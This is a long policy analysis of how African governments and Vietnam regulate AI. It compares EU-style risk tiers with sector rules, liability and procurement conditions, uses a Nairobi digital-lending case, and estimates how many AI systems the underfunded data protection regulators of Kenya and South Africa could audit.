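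Mauritius adopted Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, but its most specific binding rules cover only investment advice provided by software with little human involvement. Since 2021, companies have needed a licence from the Financial Services Commission to offer this service. The regulator can therefore examine a company before it has any customers, and the small number of applicants suits a country of about 1.3 million people. For automated decisions outside finance, such as rejecting a job applicant or diagnosing a patient, Mauritians depend mainly on their 2017 data protection act, which gives them rights similar to those in Kenya.

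Either approach would be easier for an African government to start than a comprehensive statute. Rwanda's central bank has also started with finance, though with guidelines rather than a licence. The weakness in both cases is that people are protected only where a regulator already exists and takes an interest.

### Does a quick law deter investors or protect people?

Kenya's Senate committee feared that an early statute would drive developers out of the market. Vietnam should be a good test of this, but there is no useful evidence yet. In August 2026 its science ministry was encouraging international companies to invest more in research, training and AI infrastructure, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment*. That doesn't show whether investment has risen or fallen since the law took effect.

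Even good investment figures would be hard to interpret. The law that regulates AI in Vietnam also promises tax incentives, a national AI fund, vouchers for computing and help for small companies with the cost of conformity assessments. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* reported that in October the government was also offering legal protection to Vietnamese generative AI systems during sandbox tests. Subsidies might raise investment, and chip prices or trade policy might lower it, regardless of how the regulation affects it. A fair test would compare AI spending in Vietnam with spending in similar economies that have no AI statute, for several years before and after 2026.

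Vietnam's removal of revenue-based fines suggests that its lawmakers worried about the burden on companies, but it doesn't show that any companies would have left. Brazil's experience is also inconclusive. Companies there have avoided new duties so far, but they have spent almost two years not knowing which duties they will face, and that uncertainty could also put off investors.

There is just as little evidence that these laws protect people. A Vietnamese patient harmed by high-risk software may now have a clearer claim for compensation, but no successful claim appears to be public. Nobody has published a comparison of errors, complaints or discrimination before and after the law. The best-known action against a foreign AI developer in these five countries is Brazil's 2024 order against Meta's use of personal data for AI training, which the authority issued under the older privacy law.

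Vietnam's experience supports publishing the high-risk list and opening the portal before notices are due. Its government could have set the deadline for notices a few months later with little effect on the overall timetable, since most existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health care, education and finance have until 1 September 2027. Until those dates, a hospital or bank can generally keep using an older system that doesn't meet the new requirements, unless the authorities decide that it could cause serious harm.

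## Do risk-tier rules borrowed from Europe fit local institutions?

Risk-tier rules borrowed from Europe only partly fit local institutions. The idea of heavier duties for riskier uses is easy to copy, but the EU's version relies on technical standards, inspectors and suppliers that document their systems, which South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda mostly lack for AI. Under Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, a Nairobi lender that scores borrowers with a foreign model would have to assess a system whose workings it can't inspect, and nobody would have to check the assessment. Kenya's data protection law, which is also based on European rules, already gives borrowers much of what the Bill would provide.

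### How European rules spread

Lawyers have argued about legal transplants for half a century. Alan Watson, who popularised the term in 1974, thought law normally changed by borrowing and that a rule could work in a society very different from the one that wrote it. Otto Kahn-Freund warned in the same year that rules closely tied to a country's distribution of power are much harder to move. In 1997 Pierre Legrand called transplants impossible, because judges and officials in the new country read the same words differently. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries in 2003 and found that legal institutions worked better where a country had adapted foreign law to its own conditions, or where people already knew its principles.

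Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. In her account, companies follow EU rules worldwide when the EU market is too large to give up, the rules are strict and well enforced, and a separate version for other countries would cost too much. Scholars call this the de facto effect, and call it the de jure effect when governments copy the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both from a third route, in which EU law itself applies to companies abroad.

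How much European rules affect AI products sold elsewhere probably depends on the type of AI. A frontier developer usually sells the same model around the world, so European duties on its training could benefit Kenyans without any Kenyan law. A credit-scoring company can more easily sell a separate version in Nairobi without the documentation Europe requires.

Governments have been slower to copy the EU's AI Act than many Europeans expected. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* named only Peru, Canada and Brazil as places with similar laws or drafts, and Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicts that the Act will have limited influence. But Vietnam has since passed a statute with many of the Act's concepts, and bills in Kenya and Ethiopia use the EU's risk tiers. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, describe the Ethiopian draft as largely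 similar to the Act in approach. It would prohibit certain systems and impose criminal penalties for violations. The regulator would be the Ethiopian AI Institute, which also has a mandate to develop and sell AI products, so it would compete with the companies it supervises.

*AI regulation in Africa* (Stuff, 2026), by two technology law scholars, supports African AI laws but opposes copying Europe's. It argues that the EU wrote its rules for well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, and that African governments should first find out how companies and public bodies use AI locally. It cites data protection, where many African countries borrowed European law but failed to set up or fund a body to enforce it.

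But that history also supports borrowing. Kenya's Data Protection Act, which closely follows European law, now lets people who are denied a loan challenge an automated decision. *AI-enhanced cross-border data flows and economic sovereignty in Kenya and South Africa* (Genga, 2026) examines the EU's conditions for sending personal data abroad, which both countries have adopted. Whether a borrowed law works seems to depend heavily on the institutions a government builds to support it.

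### What the EU scheme takes for granted

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts and toys. The manufacturer must show that the product meets the rules before selling it, and inspectors can remove it from the market later. The table compares what this requires with what the four countries have.

| The EU scheme relies on | Position in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda |
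|---|---|
| Product-safety law | General consumer and standards laws exist in all four, but none has product rules written for AI |
| Accreditation, an official check that testing bodies are competent | South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria have national accreditation bodies; Rwanda's arrangements are less clear |
| Technical standards for AI | Draft codes of practice in Kenya and Nigeria, and financial guidelines in Rwanda; all four can adopt international standards |
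| Market surveillance | Agencies inspect physical goods, but none has a general duty to inspect AI |
| Courts | All four have them, though a lawsuit usually costs far more than a small loan is worth |
| A large market | The EU has about 450 million people and an economy roughly 50 times the size of South Africa's, Africa's largest |

Kenya has more capacity for testing and certification than critics sometimes suggest. Its accreditation service, KENAS, has had international recognition since 2017 for testing, certification and inspection, which helps Kenyan certificates gain acceptance abroad. KENAS has also accredited the Zambian standards bureau, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025), so one country's accreditation body can serve several others. The closest KENAS comes to AI is information security, where auditors check how an organisation protects its data. An organisation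 could pass such an audit and still use a model that rejects loan applications from creditworthy traders.

Local institutions lack an agreed test for AI. The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) invited comments on a code of practice for AI between April and June 2024, according to its *Cover Letter for Public Review Draft Standards* (2024). Musumba's *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence* describes a later round of work on the code, but it is unclear whether the bureau has adopted a final version.

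Europe is also still building its system. Yilma and Wodajo trace the Act back to a strategy of April 2018. By the time the postponed duties for credit scoring become enforceable, almost ten years will have passed since that strategy, even though the EU has far more money and staff than Kenya.

Product-safety law also suits single accidents better than small harms that add up. Engineers estimate a risk by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by its severity, which works for a falling lift. It works less well for a lender that wrongly refuses $30 loans to 10,000 people, because each refusal is a small harm but together they can shut a whole group of traders out of credit.

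### A loan app in Nairobi

Suppose a company in Nairobi lends small sums through a phone app. When a market trader applies, the app sends her mobile-money history to a scoring service abroad. The service returns a score, and the app rejects applicants below a set threshold.

The first step under the Bill is to classify the system. The Bill lists finance as a high-risk sector, but the lender couldn't classify its own app. In the EU, a provider does this by comparing its product with the list in Annex III. Clause 25 of the Kenyan Bill, which Oraro reproduces, requires the AI Commissioner to classify systems, using categories the minister sets by regulation. The app would have no risk class until Kenya had a Commissioner and those regulations. After that, the Commissioner might have to classify every AI system in finance, farming, schools and hospitals, unless the regulations let companies do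 it themselves.

The next step is to identify who is responsible. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority. The foreign company is the provider, because it developed the scoring service and sells it under its own name. The provider is harder to identify if the lender licenses a ready-made model and presents the scores as its own. In the EU, a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Bill covers a company that "has it developed", which fits a custom model better than a licensed one.

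The Bill also does not clearly apply to providers with no presence in Kenya, whereas Nigeria's bill explicitly covers foreign companies. This could leave a gap in the Commissioner's public register. The provider has to submit the annual compliance report, so if a foreign company never sent one, the Commissioner might not know its system existed.

Before launching the app, the lender would need separate assessments of its risks, its effects on human rights, and data protection. The lender would need a fourth if the app was likely to affect loan officers' jobs. As a private company, it could do all of these itself, so Kenya's lack of accredited AI testers wouldn't stop the process. The lack of a standard for the assessments is a bigger problem. One lender might compare error rates for salaried workers and informal traders, while another only counted unpaid loans, and both could claim to have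 assessed the risks.

The process is most likely to break down over documents. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, studied how companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt might deal with AI suppliers and customers in Europe. They recommend that an African bank ask a European supplier for the system's:

- intended purpose and version
- performance limits and input requirements
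- arrangements for human oversight, logging and security
- updates and support after an incident

The Kenyan Bill would also require records of the training data. The foreign company may refuse to share these, citing trade secrets or security, and a small lender has little power to insist. The Bill has no equivalent of the EU Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance.

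Okoro and Radeljić suggest that a bank in this position record what is missing, seek a better contract, restrict its use of the system or formally accept the remaining risk. Accepting the risk is the easiest option for a lender, but the trader bears most of the consequences. The Bill makes it a crime to deploy a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, so the lender in Nairobi could also face prosecution because it lacked documents held by a company abroad.

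The trader may also ask why the app rejected her. If the scoring service returns only a number, the lender can't give a useful answer. If the service changes its model without telling the lender, any assessment the lender has made may be out of date.

### What Kenya's privacy regulator already requires

Kenya already has guidance for almost exactly this case. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared in July and uses a fictional digital lender, Jua Kali Credit, as one of its examples. The company scores applicants from their mobile-money history and the way they use their phones. Under the guidance, it has to:

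1. Identify a lawful ground for using the data before it starts.
2. Complete a data protection impact assessment.
3. Test whether the model unfairly disadvantages some groups.
4. Tell applicants that it uses AI scoring, which data it uses and what the score means for them.
5. Offer human review of an automated rejection and explain the main factors on request.
6. Audit the model regularly for bias.

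A lender that collected contact lists or social media activity it didn't need would break the rule against excessive data collection. If the foreign company processes data on the lender's behalf, the two need a written agreement, and any transfer abroad needs a lawful basis. The score counts as personal data, so the trader can ask to see it and have it corrected if it is based on a mistake.

The guidance also narrows the loophole for decisions that aren't "solely" automated. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner defines automated decisions as those made without "meaningful" human involvement, and an employee clicking "decline" without looking further would hardly count as meaningful involvement.

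The guidance borrows European terms too. It lists seven kinds of high-risk application, including credit scoring, hiring and health diagnostics, and defines foundation model providers separately from deployers. Kenya therefore already has something like a risk tier, run by an existing regulator. But guidance can't add to the statute, and a lender could argue in court that a duty such as the regular bias audit goes further than the Act. The guidance also calls a data protection officer mandatory for AI in health diagnostics, though it notes elsewhere that the Act says only that an organisation "may" appoint one. It doesn't solve the problem of the missing documents, but it gives the lender a good reason to choose a supplier that will share them.

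### What tiers based on use can miss

The EU's high-risk list reflects European priorities. As Okoro and Radeljić note, it includes credit scoring but excludes software that detects financial fraud. A country that copied it unchanged would leave out the kind of system that reportedly froze Angela Olusola's account in Nigeria. The list in Kenya's Bill is cruder but better on this point, because it covers all of finance and so would probably include fraud detection. Kenya's data protection office also requires an impact assessment for such systems.

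A government can also be the main source of risk. The Bill would require police to assess a facial recognition system, but the minister could write exceptions to the ban on unacceptable systems. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* lists government social scoring and intrusive surveillance among the banned practices, but neither appears in the Bill's text. The Bill's use of the EU's risk labels may have led readers to assume that it also adopts the EU's list of banned practices.

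Kenyan judges have sometimes been a stronger check. In 2021 the High Court stopped the rollout of a national digital identity card because the government hadn't first assessed its effects on data protection. The data protection office now tells public bodies not to use live biometric surveillance without specific legal authority. However, the Data Protection Act has a national security exemption that officials could invoke in these cases.

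Tiers also classify a system by its use and largely ignore how people made it. A Nairobi company that labels training data doesn't automatically become a provider under the EU Act, according to Okoro and Radeljić. It may have to give its European customer information about its methods, but that wouldn't protect its workers from low pay or disturbing material. Kenyan content moderators had to rely on labour law and the constitution instead.

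Risk tiers also don't account for how well a system works in different languages. A health chatbot falls in the same tier in English and Hausa, even if it gives much worse answers in Hausa. A government could catch such failures by requiring companies to test a product in every language they offer it in, whatever its tier. Kenya's data protection office takes a step in this direction by telling organisations to test AI on data that represents the people it will affect.

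The informal economy is harder to cover. Speaking about the pandemic in 2020, the Ugandan lecturer Fred Muhumuza, quoted by Techpoint Africa, warned against copying economic policies from countries where most workers have salaries. The same applies to AI in hiring, because rules for software that ranks CVs don't help street vendors, who don't write CVs. Small businesses also have to comply with the law themselves. They produce between 24% and 32% of Kenya's output, according to Oraro, and many buy AI as part of a cheap subscription with no chance to negotiate.

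The Kenyan Bill also sets no separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, though it defines generative AI. It copies the EU Act's risk tiers but leaves out the chapter on these models, which is aimed at frontier developers. This gap would matter if the scoring service in the loan example had built its product on a frontier model, because a third company would then hold some of the relevant documents.

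Some harms come from running AI, whatever it is used for. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points out that the African Union's strategy sorts risks differently from the EU Act and includes electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demand for water. Kenya's Bill makes a real local change by adding the environment to the grounds for classifying a system, but this may not help much, because a data centre uses the same water whether its chips score loans or filter spam. A permit for the data centre would control its water use more directly.

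### The case for borrowing

If "provider", "deployer" and "high-risk" mean roughly the same in Nairobi and Brussels, a lawyer can adapt one contract for both places and regulators can compare cases. Drafters who borrow European rules also start from a text that experts and lobbyists have argued over for years. But Kenya copied the labels without the detailed lists and procedures, so its regulators would still have to do most of the expensive work of writing them.

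Market access is a weaker reason to adopt EU-style rules. A Kenyan company that supplies credit scores to a European bank may have to follow the EU AI Act whatever Kenyan law requires, because the Act can apply when an AI system's output is used in the EU. The bank may also require evidence of compliance in its contract.

Complying with the EU AI Act could initially cost an African firm between €193,000 and €330,000, according to a report cited by iAfrica. A company with European customers may find this worth paying, but a lender that serves only Kenyans gains no access to Europe from similar rules at home. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues more broadly that exported EU rules hold back innovation in poorer countries.

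Being able to reuse European documents is a better reason to borrow Europe's rules. Once the duties apply, a foreign company that sells credit scoring in the EU will need a technical file, and a Kenyan lender could ask for a copy. That would save both companies work if Kenyan law accepted the same format. The file wouldn't show whether the model works for Kenyan traders, because a test on salaried borrowers in Germany is weak evidence of how the model performs for people with irregular incomes.

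Local rules aren't automatically better than borrowed ones. Ugwumba, a competition scholar, argues that African governments have organised their AI frameworks around "development", which is too vague a goal to base regulation on. He thinks this lets companies help write the rules that are supposed to govern them. A borrowed list of specific duties can be harder for a company to interpret in its own favour than a local commitment to promote responsible innovation.

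An article by scholars in Stuff proposes a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as health care until better rules exist. This would allow time to write those rules, but it would also need a definition of high risk, which Kenya's Bill leaves open. The High Court in Kerugoya has already refused a similar interim request as too broad. A pause could also delay tuberculosis screening for patients who have no alternative.

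### Alternatives, and what each asks of the state

Governments can control AI without a full system of risk tiers. The alternatives differ in how much they would help the rejected trader and in what the state would need to run them.

| Approach | What it could do for the trader | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sector rules | Make fair testing and explanations a condition of a lender's licence | An existing regulator with a few specialists |
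| Procurement conditions | Protect her when she uses public services, but not the loan app | Skilled buyers who can turn down a supplier |
| Liability | Let her claim compensation | Affordable courts or tribunals, and workable rules of proof |
| Incident reporting | Reveal mistakes that many lenders share | A common form and staff who follow up reports |
| Recognition of foreign assessments | Give her lender evidence it couldn't produce itself | Legal power to accept foreign documents, and a way to verify them |

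Sector rules look like the best place to start for lending. The Central Bank of Kenya already licenses digital lenders, so it can threaten to withdraw a lender's licence. Rwanda's central bank has also started with this approach, through its AI guidelines. Vellum argues that an AI commissioner might duplicate the work of Kenya's central bank. But sector rules leave out unlicensed lenders, and fields such as hiring may have no regulator with similar power.

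A public body can refuse to buy a system that comes without documents, and it needs no new statute to make this a condition of procurement. The data protection office gives the example of a hospital network that, before signing a contract, makes the supplier explain its model's design, data needs and ability to justify its results. Public hospitals and schools could do the same. This is harder when a company or donor offers the software for free, because officials may feel they have no right to make demands.

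Under liability rules, victims do most of the work instead of regulators. The trader would have to learn that software rejected her, show that it made a mistake and prove how much she lost. Few people would do this over a $30 loan. A rule like Vietnam's, which makes the deployer pay first, would give her one clear party to sue in Nairobi. Liability works better for a serious injury in a hospital than for many small losses, unless victims can bring a claim together.

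Kenya has the beginnings of an incident reporting system. An organisation must tell the data protection office about a risky data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, and a foreign company processing data on its behalf must alert the organisation within 48 hours. Kenya's guidance also tells organisations to keep a register of discriminatory results, widespread errors and other AI incidents. A lender must therefore report a stolen database to the regulator quickly, but may record a biased scoring model only in its own register. Requiring lenders to submit that register once a year would cost the state little, though it would miss rejections that nobody recognised as mistakes.

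Recognising foreign assessments seems the cheapest option, because another country does the technical work. But the EU lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves, so Kenya would mostly be recognising a seller's own declaration. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, allows outside certification, but it covers how an organisation runs its AI work and doesn't establish that a particular model is accurate. Such certification is also new in rich countries. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes its approval of the standards company BSI as its first for AI management systems.

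The central bank could combine several of these approaches in a lender's licence by asking for the supplier's European file where one exists, a test on Kenyan borrowers that includes informal traders, and a yearly list of errors. This would need a few specialists at the central bank but no new agency. Kenya would still need a short statute for police surveillance, hiring and schools, where no regulator can withdraw a licence. The statute would list the dangerous uses and who must check them.

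## How much can the regulators enforce?

Data protection authorities in these countries can handle hundreds or thousands of complaints a year, but could probably examine only a few dozen AI systems closely. South Africa's and Kenya's authorities each have a yearly budget of roughly $7 million to $8 million. If ten trained inspectors spent 200 hours on each high-risk system, they could examine about 75 a year. Outside auditors, fees and shared testing could raise that number, but each would make the regulator more dependent on others.

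### Where a complaint can get stuck

Suppose the rejected market trader complains to a data protection authority about the lender's scoring model. The authority needs an investigator with time for her case, money for tests and lawyers, access to the model, and someone who understands it. It also needs the legal power to order a remedy and enough independence to use that power. A lack of any of these can stop the case.

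Staff time is already short in South Africa. The Information Regulator's *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) sets a target of completing half of complex privacy complaints within twelve months, down from the 66% the regulator achieved in 2024/25. For simple complaints, which should take three months, the target is 70%, down from 90%. The regulator trains specialists in privacy and cybersecurity, but private companies then hire them at higher pay. It also has no automated system for managing cases. A complaint about a scoring model would almost certainly count as complex, so the trader could easily wait more than a year.

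Even when an investigator is available, the regulator can run out of money for a case. After salaries, its data protection division has R946,000 (under $60,000) for all its purchases in 2026/27. One independent test of a scoring model could use up much of that. The regulator also expects budget constraints to limit its ability to bring or defend court cases, and it is considering settling more of them. A large lender could therefore gain a lot by threatening a long appeal.

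Investigators also have to know what to ask for. A lender might hand over its model's overall error rate, and someone without statistical training might not realize that the rate is much higher for informal traders. Even a skilled investigator may not get access to the model. South Africa's regulator can summon witnesses, demand records and search premises, but a search in Johannesburg won't produce a model that runs on a server abroad. Kenya's AI Bill would have given a commissioner the power to see training data, according to TechCabal, but the commissioner would have run into the same problem.

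A regulator's legal powers may be narrower than it thinks. South Africa's regulator tried to stop newspapers from publishing school-leaving exam results because it considered this a breach of pupils' privacy. The High Court found that the published lists didn't identify the pupils. It cancelled the regulator's notices in December 2025 and denied permission to appeal in June 2026, according to Michalsons, though the regulator is still pursuing the case. In Kenya, low fines limit enforcement. The Data Protection Act caps a fine at 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so even a multinational's fine can't exceed about $39,000.

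A regulator's independence matters most when the government breaks the law. South Africa's regulator was still a branch of the justice department when it fined the department R5 million in 2023. It formally became a separate public entity in March 2024, but two years later it hadn't finished moving out of the department and still relied on its systems. Two of the regulator's member seats were also vacant in April 2026, according to the South African Government's *Parliament shortlists candidates for vacancies at Information Regulator*. Kenya's data protection office receives most of its money through the government's ICT department, which also promotes AI. Rwanda's authority is part of the National Cyber Security Authority, so a complaint about state surveillance could put it in an awkward position.

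### Budgets and caseloads

The best figures are for South Africa and Kenya. South Africa's come from the regulator's plan, except for its caseload, which comes from DataGuidance's *South Africa*. Kenya's come from the annual report of its data protection office, published with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The figures cover different years, so small differences between the countries mean little.

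| | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unclear | About 100 (2025) |
| Yearly budget | R140.3 million, roughly $8 million (2026/27) | 860.3 million shillings, $6.7 million (2024/25) |
| Privacy complaints received | 982 (2023/24) | 2,071 (2024/25) |
| Complaints resolved | 682 | 1,988 |
| Organisations inspected for privacy | 14 | 46 |
| Fines | R5 million imposed on the justice department (2023) | 754,454 shillings, under $6,000, collected (2024/25) |

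The Kenyan staff number is an estimate based on the Auditor-General's finding that two employees with disabilities made up about 2% of the workforce. That implies a staff of between 80 and 133 people.

Kenya's office has the smaller budget but probably spends more on data protection, because South Africa's regulator also enforces the country's freedom of information law. Only R22.4 million of the South African budget goes directly to data protection. Another R82.9 million goes to administration, which includes legal services and computing.

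Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) had resolved 7,497 of the 7,611 complaints it received by the end of May 2025, according to its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), an application for an international privacy award. The law gives the office 90 days for each complaint. In 2024/25, however, it issued only 101 formal determinations, about one for every 20 complaints it resolved. Some of the others may have been settled or fallen outside the law, but the office's annual report doesn't give a breakdown. By January 2026 the office had ordered compensation 184 times out of 9,061 complaints, according to allAfrica.

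The ODPC's annual report is also inconsistent. The text lists 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in 2024/25, while a table lists 16 and 20. The report mentions 89 litigation matters in one place and no court cases in another. The Auditor-General approved the accounts but gave no assurance on these performance figures, so they are less reliable than the budget numbers.

Nigeria's data protection commission has imposed much larger fines, including one of ₦555.8 million (roughly $400,000) on Fidelity Bank in August 2024, about ten times the maximum under Kenya's law. It is unclear whether the bank paid. A year later the commission gave nearly 1,400 banks, insurers, gaming companies and other organisations 21 days to show that they were complying with Nigeria's data protection law. Demanding this evidence takes far less work than inspecting them one by one. The current staff, budget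 and yearly caseload of the commission and of Rwanda's authority are unclear.

Besides complaints, South Africa's regulator handles reports of data breaches. Organisations reported 2,374 breaches in 2024/25, according to ITWeb. Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* reports that the number could exceed 3,000 in 2026/27. The regulator issues far fewer formal orders. It issued its first enforcement notice of 2026 on 22 May, against a Johannesburg college whose employees had complained (Michalsons' *Information Regulator*).

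Many organisations also ignore reporting duties. The *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) of South Africa's Information Regulator shows that 33% of public bodies and 2% of registered private bodies filed the freedom of information reports due for 2023/24. Kenya's AI Bill would have depended on similar annual reports to find high-risk systems. If Kenyan companies reported as rarely as South African ones, the commissioner's register would have missed most of these systems.

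In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (around $88 million). That is over ten times the budget of either African authority, and all of it is for AI. But the institute can't fine anyone, and developers mostly give it access by agreement. The EU's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025, does have legal powers over frontier developers. Rich countries' regulators also struggle with demand. Local Government Lawyer reports that freedom of information complaints to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, rose by more than 40% in 2025/26 to over 10,000, and that privacy complaints rose too.

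### How many AI systems could a regulator examine?

Neither Kenya nor South Africa appears to publish how many hours an audit takes, so any estimate has to assume a figure. Suppose that Kenya's office assigned ten of its roughly 100 staff to AI, and that each had 1,500 hours a year left after holidays, training and meetings. Together they would have 15,000 hours a year, enough for 75 audits if each took 200 hours.

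The answer changes a lot with the depth of the examination and the number of inspectors:

| Hours per system | What the inspectors might do | 5 inspectors | 10 inspectors | 20 inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Read the company's own assessment | 187 | 375 | 750 |
| 200 | Also interview staff and test the system on sample data | 37 | 75 | 150 |
| 600 | Also collect local data and run independent tests | 12 | 25 | 50 |

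A regulator that wants to look busy would choose the first row, but it would catch the fewest mistakes that way, because a lender that never tested its model on informal traders won't have the model's error rate for them in its documents.

The ODPC's record suggests that even the middle row is optimistic. The office carried out 46 audits and inspections of all kinds in 2024/25. Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* puts the total under the office's previous multi-year plan at just over 100. Lighter checks are quicker. South Africa's Information Regulator checked 108 organisations under the freedom of information law in 2023/24 but assessed only 14 for privacy, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

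Kenya's central bank had licensed more than 150 digital lenders by the middle of 2025. If each used one scoring model, ten inspectors would need two years to examine them all at 200 hours per model, and would have no time for systems used by hospitals, schools or employers. If the inspectors spent half their time on complaints, the examinations would take four years.

A similar estimate for South Africa depends on how much time staff have left after other work. The data protection division's pay budget is R21.4 million. If an average post cost R800,000, that would cover about 27 people, who would have around 40,000 hours a year. If 982 complaints took 20 hours each and 3,000 breach reports took four hours each, the division would have time left for about 44 examinations of 200 hours. If each breach report took six hours instead, it would have time for only 14, so a small change in routine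 work can remove most of a regulator's capacity to inspect AI.

Salaries are not the main obstacle in Kenya. The ODPC spent 204.8 million shillings on employees in 2024/25, or about 2 million per person if it had 100 staff. Twenty more inspectors at that rate would cost about 41 million shillings, less than 5% of the budget. Twenty AI specialists might cost three times as much, which would still be less than the 149.3 million the office spent on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns. It spent 89 million on inspections, investigations and enforcement, not counting salaries.

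That spending on awareness can be useful, because a complaint system fails if people don't know their rights. In South Africa, only 33% of people surveyed in 2023/24 were aware of their right to privacy in this sense. But an office that advertises more than it inspects will attract complaints it may not be able to investigate properly.

### Failed projects and separate databases

Regulators need working computer systems, and governments often struggle to build them. Nigeria's IT agency, NITDA, says that over 56% of the country's government IT projects fall short of expectations. According to allAfrica, the causes are flaws in procurement, design and implementation. The figure may combine projects that were late with ones that never worked, so it doesn't show that most of the money was lost. It does suggest that a new national AI register could arrive late or work poorly, and starting with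 a spreadsheet might be safer.

The same weaknesses affect the AI systems that regulators have to check. An official who couldn't write a clear contract for a payroll system will probably struggle to specify how a supplier must test an AI system for bias. Early checks on procurement could prevent some failures for less than it costs to investigate after a system has harmed someone.

Separate databases slow investigations. *Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that eight major Nigerian agencies hold valuable data on citizens in systems that share little with one another. To check whether a public benefits model wrongly rejected poor families, an investigator might need identity, income and payment records from three of these agencies. If the records used different formats or identity numbers, the investigator would have to match people by hand before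 testing the model.

Joining all the databases would solve that problem, but one breach could then expose far more about each person. For most investigations, agencies would only need to use common formats and give the regulator a limited sample when it had a legal reason to ask.

Regulators are also trying to improve their systems. South Africa's regulator plans to start accepting online applications in 2026/27 for permission to use children's data and sensitive data. Kenya's ODPC has written the specifications for a new data management system under a World Bank project. Neither change helps test AI models, but investigators would have more time for testing if they spent less on paperwork.

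### Who else could do the work, or pay for it?

Companies could pay for their own audits. Kenya's data protection office, the ODPC, already publishes a list of accredited audit firms, and Nigeria licenses private firms that help organisations prepare yearly compliance audits. This moves much of the cost away from the state, and a regulator that spends 40 hours reading a good outside audit can cover many more systems than one that does each audit from scratch. But the ODPC missed its target of 50 audits in 2024/25, partly because some private organisations couldn't afford the accredited auditors.

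The larger risk is capture, because an auditor who depends on a lender for next year's contract has a reason to overlook a biased model. The regulator could reduce that risk by choosing the auditor, collecting the fee itself and repeating a few randomly chosen audits. It would still need some technical staff to notice when an audit is poor.

Fees can pay for those staff. Organisations that register with Kenya's office paid 55.9 million shillings in 2024/25, about 6.5% of its budget and 74 times what it collected in fines. A yearly charge of about 270,000 shillings ($2,100) on each of 150 digital lenders would pay for the 20 extra inspectors at average salaries. Britain's data protection authority gets most of its money from fees on organisations that handle personal data. Fees make a regulator less dependent on a ministry but more dependent on the industry. A flat fee is also hard on small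 firms, so a charge that rises with the number of customers would be fairer. Letting the regulator keep its fines would be worse than charging fees, because the regulator would have a financial reason to find violations.

Sharing staff and tests across borders looks like a more promising way to provide technical skill. Suppose four countries each used 600 hours to test the same foreign credit-scoring service, for a total of 2,400. If a shared team did the main test in 600 hours and each country used another 100 to test the service on local borrowers, the total would be 1,000. African data protection authorities already have a network, which met in Abuja in May 2025. The OECD recommends regular exchanges between officials and a common set of AI skills for regulators. A shared team would need the legal right to see confidential files from several countries, and each regulator would still have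 to make its own decision. The country that hosted the team could gain too much influence over what the team tested.

Secondments would be quicker to arrange. A central bank could lend the data protection authority an examiner who understands credit risk for six months, and a university could lend a statistician. Engineers from AI companies also have useful knowledge, but they may go easy on a former employer or carry confidential information back to it, so they could train inspectors without working on live cases. Secondments don't solve the problem of keeping staff, which also worries the ODPC, because the borrowed experts leave too.

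Donors could pay for equipment and training that regulators' budgets don't cover. The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan* gives the cost of Kenya's data protection plan for 2025–2029. It comes to about 2.5 billion shillings a year, almost three times the 2024/25 budget of the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). But aid is falling, and donors may prefer to fund a visible conference rather than ten years of salaries. Donations can also create a conflict of interest. The ODPC received 6.1 million shillings from what its accounts call "various donors" for an international privacy day. The accounts don't name the donors, though doing so would cost nothing, so readers can't check whether the ODPC regulates any of them.

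AI tools could reduce the work by sorting breach reports, comparing a supplier's technical file with the legal requirements and writing test cases in Swahili or Hausa. If they cut an examination from 200 hours to 100, ten inspectors could complete 150 a year instead of 75. The ODPC already has a chatbot that answers questions about data protection. But a regulator using AI tools could come to depend on the companies it oversees and send them confidential evidence. To protect sensitive files, it could run an open model on its own computers. Staff would also have to check any AI output used in a decision, as the invented references in South Africa's draft AI policy showed.

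### Does capacity come only after a law?

Supporters of early AI legislation can argue that no finance ministry will pay for inspectors who have nothing to enforce, so a country that waits for enforcement capacity before passing a law will never get either. Kenya's experience with data protection supports this argument, since very little of what its data protection office has done would have happened without the Data Protection Act. Parliament passed the Act in 2019, and the first commissioner took office in November 2020. *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) reports that the office registered 7,223 organisations and resolved 6,516 complaints in its first five years. It now has seven regional offices.

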